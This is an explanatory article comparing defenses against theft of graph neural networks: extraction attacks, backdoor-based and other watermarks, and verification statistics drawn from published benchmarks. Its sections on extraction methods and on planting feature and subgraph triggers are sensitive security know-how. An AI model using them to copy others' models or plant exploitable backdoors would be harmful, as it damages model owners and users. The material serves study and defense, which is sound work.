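# Defending graph neural networks against theft: watermarking, output perturbation and query-pattern detection compared

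## How graph neural networks are stolen, and what each defense protects

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about things and the connections between them, such as people and their friendships, bank accounts and the payments that link them, or atoms and their bonds. Companies use GNNs to recommend products, flag fraud and predict the properties of candidate drugs. Some sell access to their models over the internet. Customers send queries and receive predictions, but the model stays on the owner's server.

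A customer who collects enough answers from a graph neural network (GNN) can train a copy on them, and the copy may agree with the original on nine inputs out of ten. Owners have three kinds of defense. A watermark is a secret behavior that the owner trains into the model to recognize a copy later. Output perturbation makes the answers less informative by adding noise, rounding them or withholding part of them. Query-pattern detection looks for signs of copying in the queries, and when it finds them, the service refuses to answer or degrades its answers. How much each defense can achieve depends on how the theft works, which in turn depends on how a GNN computes an answer.

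### From nodes and edges to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. For example, five research papers, P, Q, R, S and T, form a graph with an edge wherever one cites another: P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T. Real datasets give each paper hundreds of features or more, but this example uses only one, how often the word "protein" appears per page.

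A GNN works by message passing. In each step, every node combines its neighbors' features with its own, most simply by averaging them. Paper S starts at 0 and its neighbors R and T start at 3 and 0, so after one step S has the value (0 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 1. All five nodes update at the same time, and a second step does the same with the new values.

| Paper | Neighbors | Feature at the start | After one step | After two steps |
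|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | 6 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Q | P, R | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| R | P, Q, S | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | R, T | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| T | S | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither T nor its only neighbor mentions proteins, but after two steps T has a value of 0.5, which came from R, two edges away.

A real GNN also multiplies the combined features by a matrix of weights at each step, and training consists of adjusting those weights. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the architecture that most of the experiments below use, two steps look like this, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write them:

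f(A, X) = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â · X · W₀) · W₁)

X holds the features, and the adjacency matrix A records which nodes share an edge. Â is A with an extra link from every node to itself, rescaled so that node j's message to node i gets the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links, including the link to itself. S has three links and R has four, so R's message to S gets the weight 1/√12, or about 0.29, instead of the 1/3 it would get in a plain average. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final numbers into a probability for each class. Training learns only the matrices W₀ and W₁, which are the owner's investment.

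Two other architectures change how a node combines its neighbors' features. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how heavily to weigh each neighbor. GraphSAGE samples the neighbors and merges their features with a function learned in training.

All three can perform three tasks. In node classification, the model labels a node, for instance with the research field of paper T. In link prediction, it estimates whether an edge should exist between two nodes, such as P and S. In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, for example to say whether a protein is an enzyme. Most research on theft concerns node classification.

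### Two ways to lose a model

The most direct way to steal a model is to take the file containing its weights. An employee can copy it, or an intruder can find it on a badly secured server. The thief then has an exact duplicate of the model, including any watermark the owner hid in it.

The other route is model extraction, which requires only a customer account. The thief sends chosen queries to the owner's deployed model, the target, records the labels or scores it returns, and trains a new model, the surrogate, to give the same answers to the same inputs. The surrogate's weights need not resemble the target's. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the two models perform alike, even when their internal structure differs.

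Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of a model's answers that are correct. A surrogate with high fidelity reproduces the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Attacks in this literature usually assume black-box access, meaning the attacker cannot see the model's weights or, usually, its architecture. Some services return only the predicted label, while others return a probability for every class. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) lists this level of detail among the factors that determine how hard extraction is. Labels alone can be enough, though, as the attacks that Wu and colleagues designed use no other output.

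### Why neighbors matter to the thief

An image classifier computes its answer from a single image, so a thief who stores the image and the answer has a complete training example. A node query yields less because the answer also depends on other parts of the graph. In the example above, deleting the edge between R and S changes neither T's features nor T's own edge, but T's value after two steps drops from 0.5 to zero. A thief who stored only T's features and label therefore lacks part of the input that produced the label.

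Wu and colleagues built their attacks around this gap. They classified attackers by three kinds of knowledge: the features of the nodes they query, the edges around those nodes, and a "shadow graph", which is a separate graph from the same domain, such as another community in the same social network. Excluding the attacker who has none of these leaves seven possible combinations.

In the first case the thief controls a few nodes, perhaps some accounts in a financial network, and knows their features and the connections up to two edges away. The thief queries these nodes to get their labels, then estimates the missing features of the surrounding nodes. Each estimate blends the known features one and two edges away, dividing each contribution by the contributing node's number of edges so that nodes with many edges count for less. The thief then trains a two-layer GCN on the completed graph,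 using labels only for the queried nodes. A thief who has features but no edges must generate plausible edges from the features. If the thief has edges but no features, each node gets an arbitrary identifying code, and the model learns from the graph's structure.

On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven fields, the first attack reached 89.6% fidelity. An ordinary neural network that ignored the edges reached 59.0%, so about 30 points came from taking the graph into account. Versions of the attack with features alone and edges alone reached 82.5% and 80.9%, respectively. The edges-only version did much worse on CiteSeer, a similar citation network, where it reached 60.2%, compared with 63.2% for the ordinary network.

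In one of the seven cases, the thief has only a shadow graph and trains on that graph and its labels. As Wu and colleagues describe the method, it never queries the target, yet fidelity on Cora was 79.0%. Two models that learn the same task from similar data will agree most of the time without any theft. On a graph like Cora, then, a fidelity in the high seventies is weak evidence of copying, and the thief's gain is the last ten or fifteen points.

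Wu's thief queries nodes of the graph on which the owner trained the target. Later attacks relaxed this assumption, since many GNNs can also label nodes and graphs that were absent from training. Yun Shen and colleagues attacked such models in 2022 with a method called GNNStealing. According to *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), the method has two settings, one in which the thief has the query graphs with their edges and one in which the structure is missing. Each setting has several versions, depending on what the target returns, and *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) counts six attacks in total.

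Other researchers have tried to get more from each query. CEGA (Zebin Wang and colleagues, 2025) picks the next nodes to query by how central they are in the graph and how uncertain the current surrogate's predictions for them are. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) addresses services that allow very few queries.

The largest step was removing the need for real data. Yuanxin Zhuang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a thief can train a generator to invent graphs, including their features and edges, then send those as queries and learn from the answers. Inventing a node is hard because its neighbors must be invented too. Researchers call such attacks data-free, unlike data-driven attacks, which query real nodes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) points out that keeping the training data secret may therefore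 not protect the model trained on it.

### A common test for attacks and defenses

These papers used different graphs, different numbers of queries and different assumptions about what the thief knows, so their figures are not directly comparable. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reran twelve attacks and twelve defenses under one protocol on ten public graphs. It is the main source for comparisons between defenses.

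The attacks are six versions of Wu's (MEA0 to MEA5), three variants of Zhuang's data-free method, CEGA, a 2019 adversarial attack (AdvMEA), and a method that reconstructs missing edges (Realistic). The defenses include four watermarks and one fingerprint, which is a signature that the owner reads from the model's existing behavior without embedding anything. Two more defenses add noise to the scores, two round or withhold them, and three react to suspicious queries. Most experiments used three random seeds, and a few used ten. The default target is a small GCN with 16 hidden units.

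The query budget, the number of queries the thief may make, is set by a multiplier with five values from 0.05 to 1.00. The multipliers appear to be fractions of the whole graph, although one passage in the paper describes them as fractions of the test set. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, a multiplier of 0.02 means 54 queries and 0.75 means 2,031. If those counts are literal, a thief with the largest budget has already queried the nodes on which the benchmark measures fidelity, even though the protocol calls for separate splits. Results at the small and medium budgets are therefore safer to rely on.

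Zhao and colleagues test attacks and defenses separately and then together, in three tracks. In the first, they attack undefended targets. In the second, they measure each defense on the protected model. In the third, they run every attack against every defended target and then check the surrogate for the owner's mark.

### How easy theft is without a defense

MEA0, the simplest attack in Wu's family, reached 68.5% fidelity on Cora with 54 queries and 87.5% with 2,031. In Wu's experiments, a shadow graph achieved 79% with no queries, so the 54-query copy was worse than one made without queries, while the 2,031-query copy was good. Better attacks need fewer queries. CEGA reached 91.5% on Cora at budget 0.25, or roughly 680 queries. The strongest attacks exceed 90% on most of the ten graphs at medium budgets, and extra queries beyond that point add little for most of the data-driven attacks.

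These are reimplementations, and their results differ from those in the original papers, but not enough to change the overall conclusions. Wu's six attacks scored 3 to 14 points higher on Cora than in the original paper, but the thief also had a larger budget. CEGA reached about 90% on CoauthorCS, a network of researchers who have published together, compared with the 93.4% originally reported with 300 queries.

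Hiding part of the graph did not help. Averaged over seven graphs and all five budgets, MEA0 reached 83.8% fidelity with both features and edges, 84.7% with features alone and 85.2% with edges alone. It did need some real input, and without any it collapsed to 19.6%. The best of the data-free attacks averaged 89.8%, the highest of all twelve, and real data made no difference to it. (On the three graphs outside this average, MEA0 kept its full fidelity even in the supposedly data-free condition, for no obvious reason, so the collapse rests on seven graphs.)

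Data-free attacks sometimes fail outright. On Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, one variant produced surrogates that predicted the same class for every node. This happened in three to six of ten runs, depending on the budget, and larger budgets did not prevent it. A thief would notice such a failure at once and could try again.

Keeping the architecture secret also offers little protection. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the three architectures as target with each as surrogate, the worst mismatch on Cora still gave 83.3%, about four points below the matched case. The loss was larger on Computers, where a GraphSAGE surrogate of a GCN target reached 45.9%, against 75.8% for a GCN surrogate. But the small default GCN was unstable on that graph. Undefended, it averaged only 44.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 22 points between seeds, so results on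 Computers that rely on it call for caution. A larger GCN with 128 hidden units was stable on the same graph, at 75.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

Results for the other two tasks look similar. In link prediction on Cora, most attacks had fidelities between 90% and 98% at budget 0.25. In graph classification, most of the attacks tested exceeded 95% fidelity on the PROTEINS dataset, but fidelities ranged from 29% to 93% on the ENZYMES dataset.

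### Does the kind of graph matter?

In most of the benchmark's graphs, neighbors tend to belong to the same class, as when papers cite others in their own field. Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and a graph with low homophily is called heterophilic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that heterophilic graphs are systematically harder to steal from. This is plausible because a few labels reveal more about a neighborhood when its nodes are alike. The table shows homophily and the best result of any attack at budget 0.25, rounded to whole points, for six of the ten graphs.

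| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Homophily | Accuracy of the undefended target (%) | Highest fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.81 | 79 | 92 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 0.74 | 68 | 88 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.80 | 78 | 95 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 169,343 | 40 | 0.70 | 38 | 82 |
| AmazonRatings | 24,492 | 5 | 0.45 | 42 | 95 |
| RomanEmpire | 22,662 | 18 | 0.29 | 43 | 81 |

RomanEmpire, a graph built from Wikipedia text, seems to support the claim, but AmazonRatings does not. On RomanEmpire, the best data-driven attack reached 77% fidelity, and AdvMEA, which appears to rely on similar neighbors, reached only 21.9%. Fewer than half of the edges in AmazonRatings join nodes of the same class, yet the strongest data-driven attacks reached 93% or more. Those surrogates have high fidelity but low accuracy, because the target is right on only 42% of the nodes and they reproduce its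 errors.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the exception to its labels, which are product ratings from one to five, so a neighbor's rating of four still helps predict a node's rating of five. The number of classes could also matter. OGBN-Arxiv, a large citation network, is fairly homophilic but has 40 classes, and its best fidelity is almost as low as RomanEmpire's. But class count cannot fully explain the differences either, because fidelity is roughly 90% on CoauthorCS, which has 15 classes. Two heterophilic graphs are too few to separate these influences.

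The size of the RomanEmpire effect is uncertain too. MEA0 scored 77.0% there in the main experiment but between 62% and 65% in a separate set of runs with other budgets. Zhao and colleagues take the flat curve in those runs as evidence that the graph's structure imposes a ceiling near 64%. Their other results make that hard to accept, because against the same kind of GCN target, a GraphSAGE surrogate reached 82.7% and one data-free attack reached 84.3% at the full budget. The ceiling seems specific to one combination of attack and surrogate. A model trained on a heterophilic graph may be somewhat harder to steal, but its owner should not count that as a defense.

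### What each family of defense can protect

A thief can copy a model's weights or train a surrogate on its answers, and the two kinds of theft call for different protection. Perturbation and detection act on the answers the service returns, so they are useless once someone has copied the weights. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it is embedded in the weights, so an exact copy contains it. It is much harder to say whether a surrogate also inherits the watermark.

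| Defense | When it acts | What it protects | Against copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | After the theft | The owner's ability to show that a suspect model is a copy | Useful, unless the thief removes the mark |
| Output perturbation | With every answer | The value of each answer, which falls for the thief and possibly for honest customers | No effect |
| Query-pattern detection | While a customer is sending queries | Access to useful answers, which suspicious customers lose | No effect |

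## Embedding a watermark in a graph neural network

To embed a watermark, the owner trains the target model to give pre-arranged answers to secret inputs. An independently trained model is unlikely to give those answers, so if a suspect model does, that is evidence that it came from the target. This works because neural networks can memorize a few odd examples while learning their ordinary task. But memorizing uses some of the model's capacity, and a secret set that is too large or badly chosen weakens the watermark or lowers accuracy on the ordinary task.

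### From secret inputs to a stored key

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas et al., 2021) describes a procedure that most GNN watermarks follow with small changes.

1. The owner chooses the secret inputs. These can be altered nodes, altered graphs or an entirely artificial graph.
2. The owner chooses the answers. They should be wrong or arbitrary, since a suspect model that answers correctly proves nothing. Xu and colleagues alter only examples whose true label differs from the one they want to teach.
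3. The owner trains the model on ordinary and secret examples together. Xu and colleagues start from a finished model and continue its training, so an owner can also mark a model that already exists.
4. The owner stores the key, which consists of the secret inputs and the expected answers. A node's prediction depends on its neighbors, so the key must include the graph around each secret node.

In step 3, training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. With a watermark, the loss has two parts:

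L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_wm(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L_task is the average error on the ordinary training examples, and L_wm is the average error on the secret ones. Both are usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired label. A probability of 0.95 adds an error of 0.05, while a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, so the answers that are furthest off have the most effect on training.

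The weight λ sets how much the watermark counts in training. If λ is zero, the model learns no watermark, and if it is very large, the model fits the watermark but loses accuracy on its ordinary task. Some designs have no explicit λ because the mix of training data sets this balance. For example, when Xu and colleagues watermark a model that classifies whole graphs, they can continue training it on equal numbers of original graphs and altered copies, which amounts to setting λ to 1.

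In a GNN, unlike in an image model, message passing carries a secret node's altered features to its neighbors, so teaching the model a wrong answer for that node can disturb its predictions for nearby nodes. Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, give this as one reason watermarks designed for image models transfer badly to GNNs.

### A random graph as the key

Xiangyu Zhao, Hanzhou Wu and Xinpeng Zhang published the first GNN watermark of this kind in 2021. The owner generates a graph by linking pairs of nodes at random, gives the nodes random features and labels, and trains the target model on both this graph and the real one. The random graph contains no pattern to learn, so the target model has to memorize it. A model that has never seen the random graph should match its labels only by chance, which is about one time in seven on Cora, a dataset with seven classes.

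Xu and colleagues argue that the random-graph watermark works only for inductive models, which are trained to handle new nodes and graphs. A transductive model is trained on the whole graph, including the nodes it will later have to label, with only those nodes' labels hidden. They argue that adding the key changes the graph on which such a model depends.

Zhao and colleagues found in GraphIP-Bench that models learn long keys badly, so a longer key may not give better evidence.

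| Nodes in the random graph | Verification rate on Cora (%) | Ordinary accuracy on Cora (%) | Verification rate on Computers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 53.5 | 78.8 | 71.5 |
| 200 | 34.2 | 78.3 | 30.5 |

The longer keys hardly changed ordinary accuracy, but the model failed to memorize them, probably in part because of message passing. In the five-paper example above, P and Q have the same neighborhood, so after one step of averaging both have the value 4. If the key assigned them different labels, no choice of weights in a GCN could get both right. The problem should be milder in GraphSAGE, which Zhao and colleagues use for this watermark, because it can treat a node's own features separately from its neighbors'.

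Xu and colleagues saw the same decline when they reran the 2021 method. Its verification rate fell to 79% on Cora and 38% on CiteSeer as they enlarged the key.

A low verification rate on a long key can still be good evidence. On Cora, which has seven classes, a rate of 34% on a 200-node key is 68 matches, while chance would give about 29. The verification rate therefore means little without the key length and the number of classes.

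### A trigger in the features or in the structure

Xu and colleagues adapted their watermark from backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular pattern in the input activates. Attackers plant backdoors to make a model misclassify any input that carries the pattern. In this design, the model's owner plants one as a signature.

For node classification, the owner puts the pattern in the node features. In Cora, each paper has 1,433 features, each of which is 1 if a certain word appears in the paper and 0 if not. Suppose the owner picks 20 of these words, a trigger value of 0.37 and the target label "rule learning", the smallest of Cora's seven fields. The table shows what happens to one paper about neural networks.

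| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 chosen features | 1 for two words, 0 for the other 18 | 0.37 for all 20 |
| The other 1,413 features | Original values | Same values |
| Citations to and from the paper | Original edges | Same edges |
| Label in the training data | Neural networks | Rule learning |
| Answer of a model without the watermark | Neural networks | Most likely still neural networks |
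| Answer of the watermarked model | Neural networks | Rule learning |

The owner sets the same 20 features to 0.37 and the label to "rule learning" in 15% of the training nodes, or about 81 papers in Xu's setup. These papers come from different fields and have different neighbors. They share only the altered feature values, so the model can reduce its loss most easily by associating that pattern with the target label. After training, it should classify almost any paper with the pattern as rule learning. The method doesn't change the edges, so it also works for transductive models.

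With these settings, a watermarked GCN gave the target label to 97.6% of the marked nodes on Cora and 98.1% on CiteSeer. Its accuracy on ordinary test nodes fell from 87.2% to 86.8% on Cora and from 78.7% to 78.2% on CiteSeer.

Xu and colleagues chose a trigger of 20 features for the GCN and the GAT because shorter triggers were harder for these models to learn and longer ones reduced their ordinary accuracy, but GraphSAGE needed 35. Verification rose steeply as the share of marked nodes went from 1% to 10%, and only slightly beyond that.

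When a model classifies whole graphs, the trigger is a small subgraph. The owner picks a few nodes in a graph and rewires the edges among them to match a secret pattern. NCI1, for example, is a dataset of 4,110 chemical compounds with about 30 atoms each. With the settings Xu and colleagues recommend, the trigger is about six atoms all linked to one another, a structure ordinary molecules don't contain.

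Rewiring real molecules can destroy the structure that determines their class. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which plants the subgraph in randomly generated graphs instead. An unmarked GraphSAGE model was 75.5% accurate on NCI1. Marking real molecules reduced this to 72.0%, while marking random graphs reduced it only to 74.8%. The verification rate was also higher with random graphs, at 97.3% compared with 92.6% for real molecules.

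With the second version, however, an unmarked model is more likely to pass the test by chance. It usually gives an altered molecule its original label and fails, but with only two classes, its label for a random graph will often match the target. The owner must therefore require a higher verification rate before accusing anyone.

### Tying the watermark to ordinary data

A model can store a watermark trigger in spare capacity that ordinary inputs never use. This keeps the accuracy loss small but makes the watermark less reliable against model extraction, because a thief who sends only ordinary queries may copy the model's ordinary behavior without copying the watermark.

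Haiming Wang and colleagues designed a watermark in 2023 to prevent this, and GraphIP-Bench calls it SurviveWM. It adds a soft nearest neighbor loss, which acts on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the model computes for an input before it chooses a label. For N inputs, some ordinary and some secret, the standard form of this loss is:

S = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j in i's group, j≠i} exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / T) ]

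Here hᵢ is the representation of input i, which belongs to either the ordinary group or the secret group. The exponential is close to 1 for two inputs with similar representations and close to 0 for two that are far apart, and T sets how quickly it falls with distance. The fraction in the brackets is therefore the share of input i's neighbours, weighted by similarity, that belong to its own group. If the secret inputs form a separate cluster, the fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69.

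To tie the groups together, training has to reward a high S:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_wm(θ) − κ · S(θ)

The weight κ sets how strongly training mixes ordinary and secret inputs. Mixing makes the model process both with the same internal components, which is meant to prevent a thief from copying one behavior without the other. But the model must still give the two groups different answers, so the mixing term works against the watermark term, and λ and κ are hard to balance.

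### Triggers that are hard to notice, and triggers for links

A thief who offers a stolen model as a service sees every query, including those the owner sends to test for the watermark. If the dataset's features are all zeros and ones, a query with a value of 0.37 stands out, and the thief can refuse to answer it. A rival might also claim the same model if anyone could have made the trigger.

Linji Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with triggers meant to be imperceptible and unique to one owner. Zhao and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, the watermark barely reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora, from 83.74% to 83.40%. The method also optimizes the model's internal representations, which makes training much slower than with the other watermarks.

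Link prediction needs a different kind of key because the model's answers concern pairs of nodes. The key is a secret set of pairs, each with a pre-arranged answer about whether an edge exists. Bachina and colleagues proposed GENIE, a watermark for this task, in 2024, and Li and Liu group it with the designs that rely on backdoors. There are only two possible answers, so an unrelated model will agree with a balanced key about half the time. The owner of a link predictor needs more secret inputs than the owner of a seven-class model to make an equally strong case. GraphIP-Bench includes no watermark for link prediction.

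### How well the watermarks take hold

Zhao and colleagues tested four of these designs on the protected model, before any theft. The table shows their median results over seven homophilic graphs beside the original papers' results. For every design except the feature trigger, the original results are as Zhao and colleagues report them.

| Watermark | Verification rate (%) | Accuracy loss (points) | Result in the original paper |
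|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 72.0 | 3.93 | Verification above 90% with suitable settings |
| Feature trigger | 100.0 | 3.27 | Verification of 96–99%, accuracy loss below 1 point |
| SurviveWM | 21.8 | 0.13 | Pass-or-fail score on whole-graph tasks, not comparable |
| Imperceptible trigger | 100.0 | 1.65 | Accuracy loss of 0.34 points on Cora |

The feature trigger and the imperceptible trigger both reached a median of 100%, so their results differ from those in the original papers mainly in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used one configuration of each watermark for every graph, while the watermarks in the original papers could be tuned to each dataset. Model size may also contribute, because the benchmark's small default GCN has little spare capacity for a watermark.

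The accuracy lost to the feature trigger also seems to depend on the kind of graph. On Cora, the benchmark's watermarked model was 78.6% accurate and the undefended one 79.4%. That loss of 0.8 points is smaller than the variation between random seeds and agrees with what Xu and colleagues found, so the higher median must come from other graphs. Li and Liu tested the same watermark on six graphs with larger models. Their models lost 0.57 points on average, but 2.65 on Computers and 2.30 on Photo, which are both product networks. An owner might therefore expect to lose less than a point on a citation network and two or three points on a product network.

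Zhao and colleagues report a much larger loss of about 7.5 points for the imperceptible trigger on Cora, but the figure comes from subtracting an F1 score of 71.94 from an accuracy of 79.4. F1 combines false alarms and misses for each class, so it cannot be compared directly with accuracy. The median loss of 1.65 points is the better guide, although results varied considerably between graphs.

SurviveWM appears to do the least damage because it embedded hardly any watermark on most graphs. If the expected labels are spread evenly over the classes, a model without the watermark should pass at a rate of one divided by the number of classes. SurviveWM's pass rate was clearly higher than that on only two of the seven graphs.

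| Graph | Classes | Rate expected by chance (%) | SurviveWM verification rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 16.7 | 55.7 |
| PubMed | 3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Computers | 10 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Photo | 8 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| CoauthorCS | 15 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 5 | 20.0 | 21.8 |

The median accuracy loss of 0.13 points also doesn't reflect a failure on PubMed, where the watermarked model's F1 was 25.3%. That is not far above the 19.5% that a model can get by always predicting the same class. With the feature trigger, F1 was 77.0%.

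These results may reflect the adaptation more than the original design. Wang and colleagues built SurviveWM to classify whole graphs, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it for node classification. In another part of the benchmark, the protected SurviveWM model on Computers passes 100% of its tests instead of 11%, so the two parts evidently did not embed or score the watermark in the same way.

### How settings can ruin a watermark

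Like the random-graph key, SurviveWM's watermark can get weaker when the owner applies more of it. Raising its defense ratio from 0.05 to 0.3 on Cora cut the verification rate from 79.3% to 17.9% and accuracy from 81.0% to 77.0%. On Computers, the verification rate stayed near 11% at every setting.

The feature trigger was much less sensitive to the trigger rate on Cora than on Computers. When Zhao and colleagues varied the rate from 0.005 to 0.1 on Cora, verification stayed at 100% and accuracy stayed between 77% and 79%. On Computers, the same change reduced verification from 100% to 55%, and accuracy ranged from 3% to 33%. The default GCN's instability on that graph probably explains much of the damage. In Li and Liu's experiments, a larger model with a feature trigger was 80.2% accurate on Computers.

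An owner should train the model several times without a watermark before adding one. If accuracy varies widely between runs, the model needs fixing first. The owner can then start with a small key, check verification and accuracy on the actual graph, and enlarge the key only while both remain high. Settings from a paper are a starting point, since the same configuration can succeed on one graph and fail on another.

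The comparison also has to use the same architecture with and without the watermark. On RomanEmpire, an undefended GraphSAGE model with 128 hidden units is 77.5% accurate, and the default GCN is 42.8% accurate. If an owner compared a watermarked GraphSAGE model with the plain GCN, the watermark could destroy 30 points of accuracy and still look like an improvement. (Zhao and colleagues, who use matched baselines for this reason, write that the mismatch would exaggerate the damage, but on these figures it would hide it.)

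### The security objection to backdoors

A feature trigger works on almost any node, which makes it a reliable watermark but also a security vulnerability, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it to get the target label. Li and Liu give the example of a model that detects malicious users. If the trigger's target label is "benign", a malicious user who knows the trigger can add it to an account so that the model labels the account benign.

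Li and Liu measured the danger by putting the trigger on nodes from other classes. Across six datasets, the watermarked models assigned between 83% and 100% of these nodes to the target class. Models without the watermark assigned less than 4% of them to it.

Better tuning cannot remove this problem, because the behavior that proves ownership is the same behavior an attacker can exploit. A trigger that works in 97% of the owner's tests will work about as often for an attacker who can set the same features. The trigger may also be hard to keep secret, since the owner has to test a suspect's service by sending it triggered inputs, which the suspect can record.

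The choice of target label can limit the damage. In fraud detection, an owner could make the trigger produce "fraudulent" instead of "benign", so that fraudsters would gain nothing by using it. Choosing a safe label is harder in a model with many classes, where the owner may not know which wrong answers someone could exploit.

Li and Liu make the same objection to the random-graph watermark, but it is weaker there because the key is a list of particular nodes with arbitrary labels. Someone who steals it learns how the model labels those nodes, but doesn't get a pattern they can add to their own nodes.

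### A watermark without a backdoor

Li and Liu's own design, WGLE, puts the secret in the relationship between neighboring predictions, so the model never has to learn a wrong label. For each edge, the owner calculates how similar the two nodes' predictions are and subtracts how similar their features are:

LDDE(u, v) = cos(ỹᵤ, ỹᵥ) − cos(xᵤ, xᵥ)

LDDE stands for "layer-wise distance difference on an edge". The x terms are the two nodes' features, and the ỹ terms are their predictions. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. Despite the word "distance" in LDDE's name, this function measures similarity. Before comparing the predictions, the owner takes the logarithm of each node's class probabilities and rescales the results, because raw probabilities are often too small and close together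 to compare well.

Each chosen edge stores one bit, which is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 if it is negative. For example, suppose two connected papers have a feature similarity of 0.10 and a prediction similarity of 0.08. The difference is −0.02, so the edge stores 0. To store a 1, the owner trains the model until the prediction similarity rises to, say, 0.13 and the difference becomes +0.03. The predicted probabilities shift slightly, but both papers can keep their correct labels.

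The owner looks for edges whose difference is close to zero, since a small change can flip the sign. When the secret is in the training graph itself, these edges must also join nodes from different classes. Such edges are rare in a homophilic graph, so changing them should disturb fewer other edges.

Li and Liu used 200 edges and a random string of 200 bits. Their loss adds an error term for the bits to the ordinary task loss, with no λ to adjust, and fine-tuning continues until the owner can read the string from the model. A GraphSAGE model on Photo matched 46% of the string before fine-tuning, about what chance would give, and 98% afterward. A watermarked model on Computers matched only 87.6%.

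A string of bits can also carry information, such as a customer's name or the date of a sale. An owner who sells copies of a model can give each buyer a different string while using the same graph and edges for all. If a copy leaks, one query with that graph can show which buyer it came from. With the backdoor designs, the owner would need a separate set of triggers for every buyer and would have to try every set on the leaked copy.

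WGLE comes in three versions, depending on what the owner has.

| What the owner has | Graph that holds the secret | Average accuracy loss over six datasets (points) | Accuracy loss on Cora (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and a large training graph | The training graph | 2.10 | 5.82 |
| The model and a small training graph | A generated graph | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Only the model | A generated graph | 0.28 | 0.02 |

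The third version has no training data to keep the model accurate, so it uses the original model as a teacher. It generates an artificial graph and adjusts the node features to make the outputs of the original and watermarked models differ as much as possible. It then trains the watermarked model to match the original's outputs while keeping the secret bits, and repeats both steps.

Cora is too small for the first version, which has to fit 200 bits and the ordinary task on the same few nodes. The other two versions reduce accuracy much less, but according to Li and Liu, only the first resists model extraction. An owner who mainly fears that someone will copy the weights can use a generated graph, while one who fears extraction has to accept the first version's larger loss of accuracy.

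The security objection does not apply to WGLE. When Li and Liu added the backdoor pattern to inputs for WGLE models, the models assigned at most 4.5% of the nodes to the target class, about the same as models without a watermark. But WGLE has two limits that the backdoor watermarks do not. It cannot protect a model that classifies whole graphs, because such a model returns one answer per graph, so the owner has no pairs of predictions to compare. It also needs the probability of every class, so an owner cannot read the string from a suspect service that returns only labels.

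## How ownership is tested, and what verification means for each defense

An owner who suspects that a model is a copy sends it the secret inputs and counts how many of the expected answers it gives. Any model will give some of those answers by chance, so the owner has to compare the count with what unrelated models score on the same inputs. Fingerprints need the same comparison. Output perturbation and query-pattern detection cannot prove ownership, although GraphIP-Bench reports a "verification" figure for them too.

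### Counting hits

Suppose a model has seven classes, its owner has a key of 20 triggers, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to one trigger in seven. If each trigger is a separate trial, the probability that an unrelated model gets at least h hits is:

P(h or more) = Σ_{k=h}^{20} C(20, k) · (1/7)^k · (6/7)^(20−k)

An unrelated model tested on 20 triggers averages just under three hits and gets three or more about 56% of the time, so three hits are no evidence of copying. An owner who accuses only at nine or more hits would wrongly accuse about one unrelated model in 1,100.

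A single trigger cannot prove ownership, because one unrelated model in seven would pass. Some keys in GraphIP-Bench seem to have contained only one trigger, so a 100% verification rate from such a key would mean a single match. Zhao and colleagues put the feature trigger on 1% of the training nodes, which is very few on a small graph. For copies of the CiteSeer and PubMed models, every average over three runs is 0%, 33.3% or 66.7%, which is consistent with testing one trigger per run.

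The number of hits an owner needs also depends on the number of classes. A link predictor has only two possible answers, so 20 triggers require 18 hits to push the probability of a lucky pass below 0.001. Longer keys help when a copy has kept only part of the watermark. If a seven-class model gives the expected answer on 30% of 20 triggers, it scores six hits, which an unrelated model would reach about 5.5% of the time. The same rate on 200 triggers gives 60 hits, which an unrelated model would reach less than one time in a million.

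### Measuring the chance rate

One in seven is only a rough estimate of how often an unrelated model will pass, because trained models do not assign labels at random. With a feature trigger the true rate can be far lower, as it was in Li and Liu's tests (less than 4%). It can also be far higher than one in seven, because many models assign strange inputs to a single class, which may happen to be the expected answer.

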